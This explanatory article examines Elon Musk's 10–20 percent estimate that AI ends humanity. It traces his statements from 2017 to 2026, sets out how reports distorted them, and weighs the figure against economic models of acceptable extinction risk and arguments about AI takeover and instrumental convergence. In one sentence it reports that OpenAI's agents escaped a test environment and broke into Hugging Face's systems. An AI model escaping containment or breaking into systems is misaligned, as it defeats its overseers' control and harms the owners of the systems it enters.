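# Elon Musk's 10–20 percent estimate that AI goes badly for humanity

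## What did Musk say in March 2024, and what does such a number mean?

Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has warned about artificial intelligence for more than a decade. He also co-founded the AI laboratory OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018, and started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. In March 2024 he estimated that there was about a 10 or 20 percent chance that AI ends humanity. Journalists have repeated the figure since, usually in lists with other prominent people's guesses. Researchers call such a number a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI leads to human extinction or some comparably bad and permanent outcome.

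### The Abundance Summit

Musk gave the figure on 19 March 2024, according to the organisers' listing, Singularity University's *2024 Abundance Summit* (2024). He was speaking by video from his jet to a Los Angeles conference run by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. The conference's theme that year was "The Great AI Debate". Diamandis released the recording on his podcast six days later, as Moonshots' *Elon Musk on AGI Safety, Superintelligence, and Neuralink* (2024). About half of the 32-minute recording covers superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task), and the rest covers brain implants and settling other planets. Musk gave the number during a wide-ranging conversation and had not set out to present a forecast.

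There are two written versions of the remark. Business Insider quoted Musk as putting the chance that AI will end humanity at "about 10% or 20% or something like that", and Diamandis published his own edited text of the exchange. The wording differs, but the versions agree on everything that matters for interpreting the number: Musk says he agrees with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, he is talking about the end of humanity, he gives no date, and he adds that the positive scenario "outweighs" the negative one.

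Musk gave two round numbers, 10 and 20 percent, and added "or something like that". That qualifier is worth quoting, but later reports rarely include it and turn his estimate into a definite range or a single value. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), for example, gives it as "around 20%".

Some reports also got the direction of agreement wrong. VCPost's *Elon Musk Claims AI Could Destroy Humanity* (2024), which drew on Business Insider, reported that Hinton had agreed with Musk, when in fact Musk had adopted a figure he attributed to Hinton. The difference matters because Hinton spent decades developing the neural networks behind current AI, so his endorsement of Musk's estimate would have given it some independent support. Anyone who counts the two men as separate sources for "10 or 20 percent" is to some extent counting Hinton twice.

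### What a p(doom) has to specify

The P stands for probability. The expression seems to have begun as shorthand on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, where the programmer Tim Tyler used it in a comment in 2009. For years it was mostly an in-joke. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model than its predecessors. Within months Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, were warning in public about where the technology might lead, and reporters started asking people for their estimates.

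People who give a p(doom) are answering different questions. A clear p(doom) specifies the outcome (what counts as doom), the time horizon (the period within which it must happen) and the condition (what the speaker assumes will happen first, such as somebody building superintelligence). Of these, Musk specified the outcome.

The outcome people have in mind when they give such a number varies a good deal. Some mean literal extinction, as Axios notes, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. In April 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave separate estimates for several outcomes. He put the chance of human extinction as a result of building powerful AI at about 20 percent, and the chance of an AI takeover at about 20 percent as well, with some overlap between them. But he put the chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly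 mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50 percent, so a list of such estimates could accurately give his as either 20 or 50 percent.

Musk's answer depends on this choice more than most. Ending humanity most naturally means extinction, and he has long treated losing control as a separate and likely outcome. On Joe Rogan's podcast in 2018 he said that AI was "not necessarily bad" but was going to be "outside of human control", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk takes a fatalistic view toward AI*. In a July 2026 conversation with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, he called it unlikely that humans would still be in charge in ten years and compared their position to that of chimpanzees, but he also called "amazing abundance" the most likely outcome, according to the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). Because his 10 or 20 percent covers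 only extinction, anyone who counts loss of control as doom should put his p(doom) well above one half.

The missing time horizon is a bigger problem. A probability of extinction can only rise as the period lengthens, so a figure without an end date has no fixed meaning. Suppose the risk is 15 percent, the middle of Musk's range, and spread evenly over the years. The risk in any one year is then about 1.6 percent if the period is a decade, or about 0.16 percent if it is a century. Those two beliefs would justify very different levels of alarm, and both fit what Musk said. Listeners tend to supply a period themselves. In the 2026 interview, Minton Beddoes asked him to suppose that "it's 10 to 20% in 10 years"; she added the ten years, which came from his forecast about control.

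Then there is the condition. A conditional probability is the probability of an event on the assumption that something else happens first. If one sets aside the ways AI might end humanity without superintelligence, the two kinds of figure are related like this:

P(doom) = P(superintelligence) × P(doom, given superintelligence)

Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of arriving within the period, and a 20 percent chance of being fatal if it does, can honestly report the risk as either 20 percent (conditional on its arrival) or 10 percent (unconditional). These happen to be the two ends of Musk's range. In 2023, Bengio combined several such inputs to reach an estimate of around 20 percent. Among them were a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale.

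Musk did not break his estimate into parts. One can guess that he meant the chance of a bad outcome if superintelligence is built, since superintelligence was the topic of that half of the conversation. The condition may make little difference in his case. He has never sounded doubtful that superintelligence is coming, and multiplying by a probability close to one would barely change his estimate. The **time horizon** would still be unclear.

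Ambiguities like these have led some people to give up on the term. In a January 2024 LessWrong post called *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King complained that the term leaves the outcome, date and conditions unclear. Others treat a quoted p(doom) mainly as a way of showing that one belongs among the people who take the risk seriously, which Musk hardly needed to do by 2024.

### What Musk had said before

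Musk had publicly warned about AI since October 2014, when he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing it was "summoning the demon". *Why Elon Musk Worries About Artificial Intelligence* (Clancy, 2017) described a week in March 2017 when Musk was busy promoting things on Twitter, and said the "unfettered rise" of AI was the one thing readers would not hear him champion.

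In March 2023, a year before the Abundance Summit, Musk signed an open letter that asked AI developers for a six-month pause and cited "profound risks to society and humanity". No pause followed. On 16 May he told CNBC that there was a strong probability of AI making life much better, but also "some chance that it goes wrong and destroys humanity". He hoped that chance was small, "but it's not zero", as reported in George Magazine's *Musk Warns There's a Chance AI 'Goes Wrong and Destroys Humanity'*. In July he launched xAI. He had been an early investor in DeepMind and a founder of OpenAI, but Fortune (2023) pointed out that he had never before pursued AI on his own.

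In September he addressed a closed meeting of US senators. According to a person in the room, he described AI as a great potential source of good that carried risks to civilisation (Edgerton, 2023, *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*). In November he appeared on stage in London with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. He talked about a world in which nobody needs a job and everyone receives a "universal high income" (Taylor, 2023), and compared AI to a magic genie. "But the probability of it going bad is not zero percent," he added. Entrepreneur described him as sounding more optimistic than he had in the spring.

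Over those months, Musk described the bad outcome first as the destruction of humanity, then as risks to civilisation, and then as AI "going bad", which could mean almost anything. He continued to give the probability as "not zero", which is compatible with both one in a thousand and one in two. His Abundance Summit remark was more informative because he returned to the most specific of these outcomes and, for the first time in this run of statements, put a number on its probability.

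### The awkward figure from 2017

Musk had given a more pessimistic number earlier. In November 2017 he showed a documentary about AI to the staff of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, and told them, "Maybe there's a five to 10 percent chance of success." Reporters took success to mean making AI safe, and several went further. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk warns there's only a small chance artificial intelligence won't kill* (2017) in effect treated the remaining 90 to 95 percent as the chance that AI would kill everyone, and reported Musk as saying that AI was "probably going to kill us all". The Independent interpreted him as giving humans a very small chance of being safe.

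In 2017 Musk gave a 5 to 10 percent chance of making AI safe, which implies a 90 to 95 percent chance of failure, but failing to make AI safe is not the same as everybody dying. Unsafe AI might cause disasters that people survive, take over the running of the world and leave humans alive, or turn out harmless by luck. Musk himself distinguished between uncontrolled AI and bad AI when he spoke to Rogan the following year. His 2017 and 2024 estimates therefore don't show that his p(doom) fell from 90 to 95 percent to 10 to 20 percent, which would be one of the most dramatic reversals anyone in this debate has made.

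It is also unclear whose success he meant. He was talking to employees about a mission he was then pursuing through Neuralink and OpenAI, and a founder can give his own project poor odds while thinking that someone else may succeed. A reporter added the words "of making AI safe", which appear in square brackets in The Independent's quotation.

The two numbers are arithmetically compatible. If success would rule out extinction, the probability of extinction is the probability of failure multiplied by the probability of extinction given failure. For a 90 to 95 percent chance of failure to produce a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction, the probability of extinction given failure has to be between about 11 and 22 percent. To hold both numbers in 2017, Musk would have had to believe that humanity survives roughly four out of five failures, or more.

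Musk's statements at the time don't suggest that he expected humanity to survive most failures, although that view is coherent. He spoke of summoning a demon and told his staff that the chance of success was 5 or 10 percent. Even if he had thought that only half of failures would lead to extinction, his p(doom) in 2017 would have been about 45 to 48 percent, more than twice the 2024 figure. It seems much more likely that he became a lot more optimistic than that his view stayed the same, but the size of the change depends on what share of failures he expected to end in extinction, which he never stated.

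In 2017, Musk said that part of the danger came from a handful of big companies leading the development of AI. Seven years later, a handful of big companies were still leading it, with far more money, and the pause he had asked for had not happened. By his own earlier reasoning, there was little reason for the odds to improve. The obvious possible explanation for his lower estimate is xAI and his idea of a truth-seeking AI, trained to be truthful and curious, which he presents as the best route to safety, but he has not said that this is why his estimate fell.

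When Musk talks about his optimism, he describes an attitude. He told Rogan in 2018 that he had tried without success to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it, and would now rather be "optimistic and wrong, than pessimistic and right". In July 2025 he called a good outcome most likely and said he would want to be around to see a bad one too (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). In 2026 Minton Beddoes told him that he had sounded worried before and now seemed relaxed, and asked whether he had changed his view. Musk replied that he had come to a "philosophical conclusion to look on the bright side", because he could see no way to stop the momentum of AI and robots.

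That is a reason to worry less, but not to think the bad outcome less probable. If anything, a technology that can't be stopped should raise the estimate. Musk also may not have changed his mind between 2017 and 2024. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reports that he said in the same interview that AI can take him from "exhilaration to terror" within a single day, so some of the difference between his two numbers may reflect his mood on the day he gave each one.

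## Has Musk's estimate changed since 2024?

Musk has returned to the question at least eight times since the Abundance Summit in March 2024. He gave a figure six times, always within his original range of 10 to 20 percent. The outcome he is estimating has varied much more.

| Occasion | Figure | Outcome named | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-In podcast, September 2024 | 80% good, 20% bad | "human annihilation" | none |
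| Future Investment Initiative, Riyadh, October 2024 | 10% to 20% | AI "goes bad" | none |
| Joe Rogan's podcast, 28 February 2025 | 20% | "annihilation" | none |
| Ted Cruz's podcast, March 2025 | 20%, "maybe 10%" | killer robots annihilating humanity | five to ten years |
| X Takeover, 2025 | 80%, "maybe 90%" good; 10% bad | a situation "like Terminator" | none |
| The Economist, July 2026 | no number; "not zero" | unspecified risk from AI and robots | none from Musk |
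| China Media Group, 23 September 2026 | 90% good, 10% bad | people being "replaced" (from the Chinese) | about ten years, implied by the question |
| Tablet's podcast *God Coded*, 1 December 2026 | no number; "not zero" | superintelligence destroying everyone or almost everyone | none |

### One number, several outcomes

On All-In, a technology and business podcast, Musk gave an 80 percent chance of "immense prosperity" and a 20 percent chance of annihilation, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk explains his 80/20 prediction for what AI means for humans* (2024). The article later gives the 20 percent as the chance of a "crisis of meaning" among people whose work machines do better. That figure can't be right, because the crisis would result from robots making everything plentiful and so would mostly fall within the 80 percent chance of prosperity. Either Musk or the reporter conflated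 the two.

Musk was vaguer in Riyadh a month later. *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) quotes him as saying there was a chance that "could be 10% to 20%, that it goes bad". The words "could be" make this the most hedged of the versions that give a number, and the wording is as loose as it was in London the year before. He also called AI "a significant existential threat" at the Riyadh event, so he probably meant something close to extinction, but listeners have to combine the two remarks to infer that.

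On Rogan's podcast the following February, Musk said "Only 20 percent chance of annihilation" as an aside. Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #2281*, which matches his quotations against a published transcript, also has him saying that the outcome would be "either super awesome or super bad" and not something in the middle. That second remark helps to explain how he uses the number. In general,

P(annihilation) = 1 − P(good outcome) − P(anything in between)

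If the only possible outcomes are a good one and annihilation, an 80 percent chance of the first leaves a 20 percent chance of the second, and Musk can cite either figure to give the same estimate. If other outcomes are possible, the chance of annihilation is at most 20 percent. For example, with a 15 percent chance of a mediocre or miserable future that people survive, the chance of annihilation would be 5 percent.

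So someone who doesn't share Musk's all-or-nothing view can't convert his "80 percent good" into a p(doom). His good outcomes also seem to include many futures in which humans aren't in charge. He told The Economist that humans would probably not be in charge in ten years. If "probably" means just over 50 percent, and the chance of a good outcome over the same period is 80 percent, then the chance of both is at least 30 percent.

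His figures at the X Takeover event don't quite add up either. He called AI "80%, maybe 90% likely to be awesome" and gave a 10 percent chance to a situation like the *Terminator* films, in which machines wage war on humanity. These total 100 percent if the good outcome has a 90 percent chance. If it has 80 percent, another 10 percent is unaccounted for, and he has told Rogan that there is no middle outcome. Nobody should expect exact figures from a man talking on a stage, but people quote these as though he had worked them out.

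### The Cruz podcast and its second life

Musk gave his most specific estimate in March 2025, on the podcast of Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas. Cruz asked how serious the chance was of killer robots annihilating humanity. Musk answered "20 per cent likely, maybe 10 per cent", over five to ten years (quoted in Reilly, *Elon Musk's AI predictions should terrify us*). He then said the glass was 80 to 90 percent full. Of the eight occasions, this is the only one on which he is known to have stated a time horizon himself. Counted from the interview, it ends between 2030 and 2035.

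The exchange was in the news again eighteen months later, when Cruz appeared on the American daytime talk show *The View* on 9 September 2026. The hosts asked him what Congress would do about AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, had said that the people building the technology "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Cruz said this reminded him of his conversation with Musk, and repeated the 10 to 20 percent estimate and his reaction to it ("Holy crap"). Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on 'The View' and Said Elon Musk Told Him* presents the retelling alongside the original exchange and dates the podcast correctly.

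Other coverage was less careful. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) placed the podcast "back in January", and its headline didn't show that the remark was a year and a half old. Treating the remark as a new estimate would wrongly move the deadline, because "five to ten years" from September 2026 ends later than "five to ten years" from March 2025. It would also create a false trend. Musk gave Chinese television a figure of 10 percent two weeks after Cruz's appearance, so somebody following the headlines could easily have concluded that his p(doom) had halved in that time.

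### What he told The Economist

The July 2026 interview is the only time anyone asked Musk directly whether he still stood by the estimate. Zanny Minton Beddoes raised it twice.

The first time she asked whether he had changed his view, she quoted the figure he had given Cruz. Musk replied that he still thought there was risk from AI and robots. "It's not zero," he said, before looking on the bright side.

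She then raised the figure again, asking if he thought there was "still a 10 to 20 percent chance" that killer robots would end humanity, and remarked that this was a high p(doom). Musk said that "in the long run, we're all dead, of course". He described the heat death of the universe, in which everything has cooled to a uniform "thin, gray soup", and concluded that life must be about the journey because the destination is terrible.

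The heat death, if it happens, is extremely far off and would follow whether or not AI kills anyone in the meantime, so it has no bearing on the probability Minton Beddoes asked about. She pointed out that ten years was not very far away and tried again, with a hypothetical about boarding a rocket that carried the same odds. Musk went along with it without disputing the odds, but that doesn't show that he accepted them, because she had phrased the question with an "if". Much later in the interview he said he wasn't claiming that everything would be great: "I'm saying there is some risk."

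Quotations from the interview need care because two transcripts are in circulation. *Elon Musk on AI*, which covers a ten-minute clip, misattributes some of Musk's sentences to the interviewer, including his account of creating OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. The transcript of The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) separates the two speakers better at these points, though it doesn't name them. In both transcripts, Minton Beddoes introduces the percentage each time and Musk never says it. The Economist's article about the interview doesn't attribute a percentage to him either.

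Several other accounts say that Musk gave the estimate in the interview. The summary above the clip transcript says he maintains that there is a 10 to 20 percent chance, but the transcript doesn't support this. In Hong Kong, the technology commentator Francis Fong presented the range as a "stark assessment" that Musk had offered in the interview. DoNews' *AI有20%的概率消灭人类* (2026) also drops the lower end, giving AI a 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity in its Chinese headline, though its text reports only that Musk did not deny the danger. The text is accurate on that point, and Musk neither reaffirmed nor withdrew the figure.

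Musk's evasion is perhaps slight evidence that his estimate hadn't dropped as far as 1 percent, since Minton Beddoes had just given him a perfect opportunity to say if it had. The evidence is weak because Musk often wanders off the question. He also had an obvious reason not to repeat to new shareholders that AI may kill them, as this was his first long interview after SpaceX, which now includes his AI business, sold shares to the public.

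### Two statements in translation

Musk did give a number two months later, to the Chinese state broadcaster China Media Group. Its finance channel, 央视财经 (2026), published his answers in Chinese. The interviewer asked what ordinary life would be like in ten years, with a billion humanoid robots in the world. Musk said he would concentrate on the optimistic prospect, which he put at 90 percent, but that nobody should ignore the 10 percent risk of being "replaced" (被替代). He spent the rest of his answer on the optimistic prospect, including a friendly robot companion for everyone. In Russia, Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026) reported a 90 percent chance of a favourable scenario and a 10 percent chance of a negative one, omitting "replaced", his only description of the bad outcome.

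The word "replace" is puzzling, but if Musk's statements are consistent, he meant the replacement of human beings altogether, which would make the 10 percent a p(doom) in roughly the original sense. He can't have meant that robots would replace people at work, because he expects that to happen almost everywhere and includes it in the good scenario. He probably didn't mean that they would replace people as the ones in charge either, because he told The Economist in July that this was more likely than not. But this reading depends heavily on a translator's choice of verb.

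Musk gave no number in his most recent statement. On 1 December 2026 the American magazine Tablet released the first episode of *God Coded*, a podcast series about AI and religion. When the host asked where humanity stood in the cycle of civilisations, Musk said that it was at its highest point so far, at least technologically. He listed things that might end this progress: a natural disaster, a world war, or a superintelligence that goes wrong and destroys all, or almost all, of us. He said the probability of that was not zero. РИА Новости's *Человечество может оказаться под угрозой из-за развития ИИ, заявил Маск* (2026) reported the remark in Russian, and 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为"黑猩猩部落* (2026) reported it in Chinese. Both translations include "almost all" and "not zero", so the meaning seems reliable.

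The phrase "almost all" is new, and it matters because civilisation could in principle recover from a catastrophe that left survivors, but not from extinction. Musk was talking about civilisations that fall and rise again.

### Changing belief or loose speech?

One can read a decline into Musk's statements. He mentioned 20 percent in all three statements from September 2024 to February 2025. With Cruz, he started at 20 and almost immediately came down to 10. He said 10 on the two later occasions when he put a number on the bad outcome, at the X Takeover and on Chinese television.

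This might be a real drift towards the bottom of his range. If so, fairly weak evidence could explain it. A 20 percent risk corresponds to odds of 1 to 4 and a 10 percent risk to odds of 1 to 9, so a careful reasoner would move from the first to the second on evidence only 2.25 times as likely in a world where AI turns out well as in one where it goes badly. Two and a half years of watching AI develop could certainly provide evidence that strong, in either direction.

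There are stronger reasons to think that he has been repeating a figure from memory. One is that he seemed to be quoting himself when he gave the X Takeover figures. The automatic transcript on PolitiQuote's *Elon Musk* has him introduce them with the words "I think I said".

Another is that Musk gives the same number to different questions. At the Abundance Summit, he was talking about AI ending humanity by any means and at any time. Cruz asked about killer robots, and Musk's answer covered a decade at most. He gave 10 or 20 percent both times, though the second event should be less likely because it is only part of the first, unless he thinks that robots are the only way AI could kill everyone and that the danger passes by 2035.

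Musk's risk estimate also doesn't seem to change with his other forecasts. In Riyadh in October 2024, he expected AI to match any human within a year or two and all humans combined about three years later, in 2028 or 2029. In July 2026, he told The Economist that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years, or about 2031. The two milestones aren't quite identical, but his timetable appears to have slipped by two or three years. Someone recalculating the risk for a fixed period would expect such a delay to lower it a little, but Musk has never connected his timetable to his risk estimate.

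Musk's return to "not zero" in July and December 2026 is weaker evidence of a change than it looks. It was his stock phrase before he gave a number, and in Riyadh he said in consecutive sentences that the chance could be 10 to 20 percent and that it wasn't zero, so he evidently considers the two compatible.

Most of the variation in Musk's figures therefore comes from loose speech, though his estimate may also have fallen slightly. A small decline would be hard to detect in a range whose top is double its bottom, and six figures, given to six different audiences about slightly different events, are too few to show one. They are better treated as one estimate that Musk has repeated than as six separate forecasts.

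## What are Musk's reasons, and do his critics accept them?

Musk has explained why he thinks AI is dangerous and why he builds it anyway, but he has not published how he arrived at 10 to 20 percent. Someone can agree that AI is dangerous but reject his estimate, or accept the estimate and still think he should close xAI.

### Chimpanzees and HAL

Musk's main argument for the danger is that people can't expect to stay in charge of something so much more intelligent than they are. In *Elon Musk on AI*, he makes this point by comparing people with chimpanzees.

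That is a decent argument that humans will lose control, but chimpanzees lost out to humans long ago and still exist. Where they are dying out, it is often because people wanted the land, and people didn't have to hate chimpanzees to take it. So the comparison supports a prediction of human extinction only if AI has a use for something that humans need. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a powerful AI pursuing almost any goal would probably use more and more energy, which is finite and which people need too.

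Musk uses HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to show how an AI might come to kill people. He explained the plot on Diamandis's Moonshots podcast in January 2026 (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026). HAL has orders to take the astronauts to an alien monolith and to keep them from knowing about it, and it concludes that it can do both by delivering them dead. Musk draws the lesson that nobody should force an AI to lie, because an AI that has to treat incompatible statements as true will go insane.

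The story doesn't quite support the moral. In Musk's telling, HAL finds a plan that satisfies both orders, so the orders weren't incompatible. The trouble is that nobody told HAL to keep the crew alive. Growiec and Prettner call this kind of failure a "too narrow proxy". If an AI maximises a goal that leaves out something people need to survive, such as oxygen or fresh water, and providing it uses up resources, the AI will cut it to the minimum. A perfectly honest AI could do the same, though it might warn the crew first.

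### The missing derivation

Neither argument yields a percentage. Growiec and Prettner have made something like a derivation on Musk's behalf, using inputs that they describe as their own illustration and not his. They use four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), that it takes over the important decisions (p₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃), and that goals which began well go wrong later and the AI can't correct them (p₄). Then

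p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The calculation for Musk, titled "Grok Will Know Better" after xAI's chatbot, uses inputs of 100, 80, 10 and 10 percent. That gives 8 percent for AI that is misaligned from the start and about 7 percent for AI that goes wrong later, or about 15 percent in total.

The first two inputs fit what Musk says, since he is sure that superintelligence is coming and expects it to take control. The total then depends almost entirely on the other two. If the chance that the AI is misaligned from the start is 30 percent instead of 10, the total roughly doubles, to 30 percent. If the chance of takeover is 80 percent, Musk must be 75 to 88 percent confident that the AI in charge will be good for humans and stay that way to arrive at a p(doom) of 10 to 20 percent.

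Someone who knows nothing about the four questions and answers 50 percent to each also gets 19 percent, which is within Musk's range. His estimate alone therefore doesn't show whether it comes from considered confidence in his safety plan or from something close to a guess.

### Would a truthful, curious AI keep humans alive?

Musk's plan is to give AI the right values while people still can. At the Abundance Summit, he compared making a superintelligence to raising a child of god-like intelligence, and said that how you raise it matters. In January 2026 he named the values as "truth, curiosity, and beauty." In his view, truth would keep the AI sane, curiosity would lead it to foster humanity because people are "more interesting than a bunch of rocks", and a sense of beauty would make the future great.

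An AI's grasp of the truth does little by itself to help humans survive. Growiec and Prettner's first reason why alignment is hard is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality principle, that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. An AI might understand exactly what people value and not have the goal of providing it. Honesty towards people would be more useful here than accurate beliefs, because people could ask an honest AI about its plans while they were still able to change them. Musk's advice against making AI lie would help with that, and it is probably the best part of his plan.

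Dangerous AIs would be curious too. An AI with almost any open-ended goal has reason to preserve itself, gather resources, work efficiently and learn about the world, because these all help it reach the goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, and Growiec and Prettner include curiosity among the drives it produces. Musk can answer that he means an AI that values curiosity for its own sake and finds people fascinating. But people would then have to be more interesting than anything else the AI could do with the same land and energy, not just more interesting than rocks. Even if they were, the AI might need only a few thousand of them, and it might prefer to experiment on them.

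Musk's argument therefore depends heavily on beauty, to which he devoted one sentence. The comparison with a child also makes shaping an AI's values sound easier than it is. A child already has most of the feelings its parents hope to shape, but Growiec and Prettner point out that an AI's final goals may differ from the ones its developers specified in training.

When Diamandis suggested that one superintelligence might suppress all others, Musk answered that AIs would compete as living things do, and that the speed of light would prevent a single mind, because distant computers can't be completely synchronised. Growiec and Prettner think that one AI may well come to dominate, since copying software costs nothing and an early lead would compound. A delay of milliseconds also doesn't obviously stop copies of an AI from sharing a goal. Competition fits badly with Musk's own plan too, because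 if AIs evolve as animals do, the ones that gather resources and copy themselves will spread, whether or not they appreciate beauty.

### Does the good scenario outweigh the bad one?

When Musk said that the good scenario outweighs the bad one, he may have meant only that it is more probable. That follows from a 10 or 20 percent chance of disaster, but it isn't a reason to build AI, just as a high survival rate isn't a reason to operate on someone with a mild headache.

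To justify building AI, the claim has to be about expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. If G is the gain from success, L the loss from disaster and p the probability of disaster, building pays if

(1 − p)G > pL

At 20 percent, G has to be greater than L/4. At 10 percent, it has to be greater than L/9.

Suppose that L is the whole value of humanity's future without superintelligence. To justify the risk, the future with it then has to be more than 25 percent better at Musk's higher figure, or 11 percent better at his lower one. Whether an age in which anyone can have anything would be that much better depends on how quickly people get less out of each extra dollar as they become richer.

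Economists use a coefficient of risk aversion to describe how quickly extra consumption adds less wellbeing. At a coefficient of 1, doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount of wellbeing, so wellbeing has no ceiling. Above 1 there is a ceiling, and a rich person may already be close to it. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, used this idea in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), to calculate how much extinction risk would be worth taking. He published the paper in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). The table gives the highest one-time risk worth taking in the working paper's model.

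| Risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth a year | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The middle row is surprising because even infinite wealth doesn't justify a 10 percent risk. Jones starts from the estimate that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. At a risk aversion of 2, this puts life today at 6 on a scale where death is 0 and infinite wealth is 7. Infinite wealth would therefore improve life by about 17 percent, which is less than the 25 percent needed to justify Musk's higher figure of 20 percent. The gain would justify a 10 percent risk if the economy would not grow otherwise, but ordinary growth would deliver half of it without AI, and the remaining half is too small.

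Musk told Diamandis that AI and robots would "saturate all human desire", which suggests that beyond some point more wealth would add nothing. Medicine would give him a better argument, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do. In the same conversation he predicted that everyone would get better medical care than the US president gets now. If AI raised life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, as in the last column, even a 20 percent risk would be worth taking at all three levels of risk aversion.

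Jones also has a simpler model, in which people choose how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year. With risk aversion set to 1 and a 1 percent annual chance of extinction, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance that everybody dies. With the same risk aversion and a 2 percent annual chance, the best choice is never to start. Over ten years, the longest period Musk gave Ted Cruz, those annual risks add up to about 10 and 18 percent. Musk moves between 10 and 20 percent as though the difference hardly mattered, but in this model a difference of about that size determines whether people should run the AI at all.

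Growiec and Prettner get more extreme results. With 30 percent growth and future wellbeing discounted at 3 percent a year, they find that the tolerable risk of immediate extinction is 45 percent at a risk aversion of 1, 0.28 percent at 1.5 and about 0.001 percent at 2. They consider risk aversion values above 1 the most realistic.

At a risk aversion of 2, Growiec and Prettner's limit is thousands of times lower than Jones's. Most of the gap comes from the level of consumption at which each model treats life as worth nothing. For Jones, that level is a seventh of average American consumption today. One can reproduce Growiec and Prettner's numbers by assuming that people today consume about 47,000 times the level at which life is worth nothing, and so already have nearly all the benefit consumption can give them. That seems too extreme, and their smallest figures deserve little trust. The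 two papers still agree that Musk's odds are acceptable at a risk aversion of 1 and unacceptable at 2, unless AI also makes people live much longer.

Both calculations assume that success brings the promised wealth. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind doubts that anyone can know this. Fortune (2026) contrasted her view with Musk's forecast that money won't matter by 2036. Musk has doubts about the good scenario too. He told Diamandis that he expected universal high income together with social unrest, and wondered whether people who got everything they wanted would like the result.

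The models may also make the gamble look better than it is. Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equal to the death of 10 percent of the population, and acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse. Growiec and Prettner add that the decision will probably fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose lives suggest they are less averse to this kind of risk than most people.

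Minton Beddoes tested Musk's aversion to the risk by asking him about boarding a rocket at the same odds. "Yes, but you can't do anything about it," he said. His answer makes sense only as a remark about AI, because a rocket passenger can stay on the ground, while everyone is already exposed to the risk from AI. A willing passenger also risks only his own life, and his willingness doesn't give him permission to risk everyone else's.

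### "Let's enjoy the ride"

If nobody can stop AI, it doesn't matter much whether building it passes an expected-value test. Musk has held for years that nobody can. In June 2023 he said he hadn't thought anyone would agree to the pause he had called for that March (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). In December 2025 he said he wanted to slow down AI and robotics but that this was impossible (Barchart, 2025, *Elon Musk Warns He Wants to ‘Slow Down AI and Robotics’*). By July 2026 his philosophy was "Let's enjoy the ride". He added that people probably shouldn't press a stop button even if there were one, because abundance was the most likely outcome. This claim is separate from the claim that AI can't be stopped, and it relies on the weak sense of "outweighs".

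The argument from inevitability has some merit. Growiec and Prettner describe a race in which every company might be better off if all of them slowed down, but none can trust the others to do it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied the same reasoning to countries when he said that America can't pause because "the Chinese won't pause", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But the same article reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Evidently a single company can slow down, at least for a while, even if the whole field can't.

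If Musk is right about the field, the remaining question is whether his joining the race lowers the risk. He thinks it does. He told Diamandis that he could be "a spectator or a participant", and that a participant could at least try to steer AI in a good direction. Even a small effect on the risk would be enough to justify or condemn his decision, because with about eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

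Musk created OpenAI to counter Google, and people from OpenAI later founded Anthropic. He told The Economist that these steps had unintentionally sped up AI. He concluded that all roads lead to acceleration and that one can be sad about it or "join the club". One could equally conclude that when Musk starts an AI company to make AI safer, he should expect it to speed up AI development.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who studies AI safety, told Business Insider in 2024 that Musk's estimate was too low. He also rejected the idea that Musk should build superintelligence before a less careful competitor does. He argued that an uncontrolled superintelligence is equally bad whoever builds it.

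Neither man expects humans to keep control of AI, but they disagree about what happens afterwards. Musk has a reason to take part if developers can give an AI values that last after they lose control of it, because then it matters a great deal who the developers are. Otherwise, one more competitor only makes that loss of control come sooner. Musk's case therefore depends on the values of truth, curiosity and beauty working roughly as he hopes, and that assumption is the weakest part of his argument.

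### What he has done

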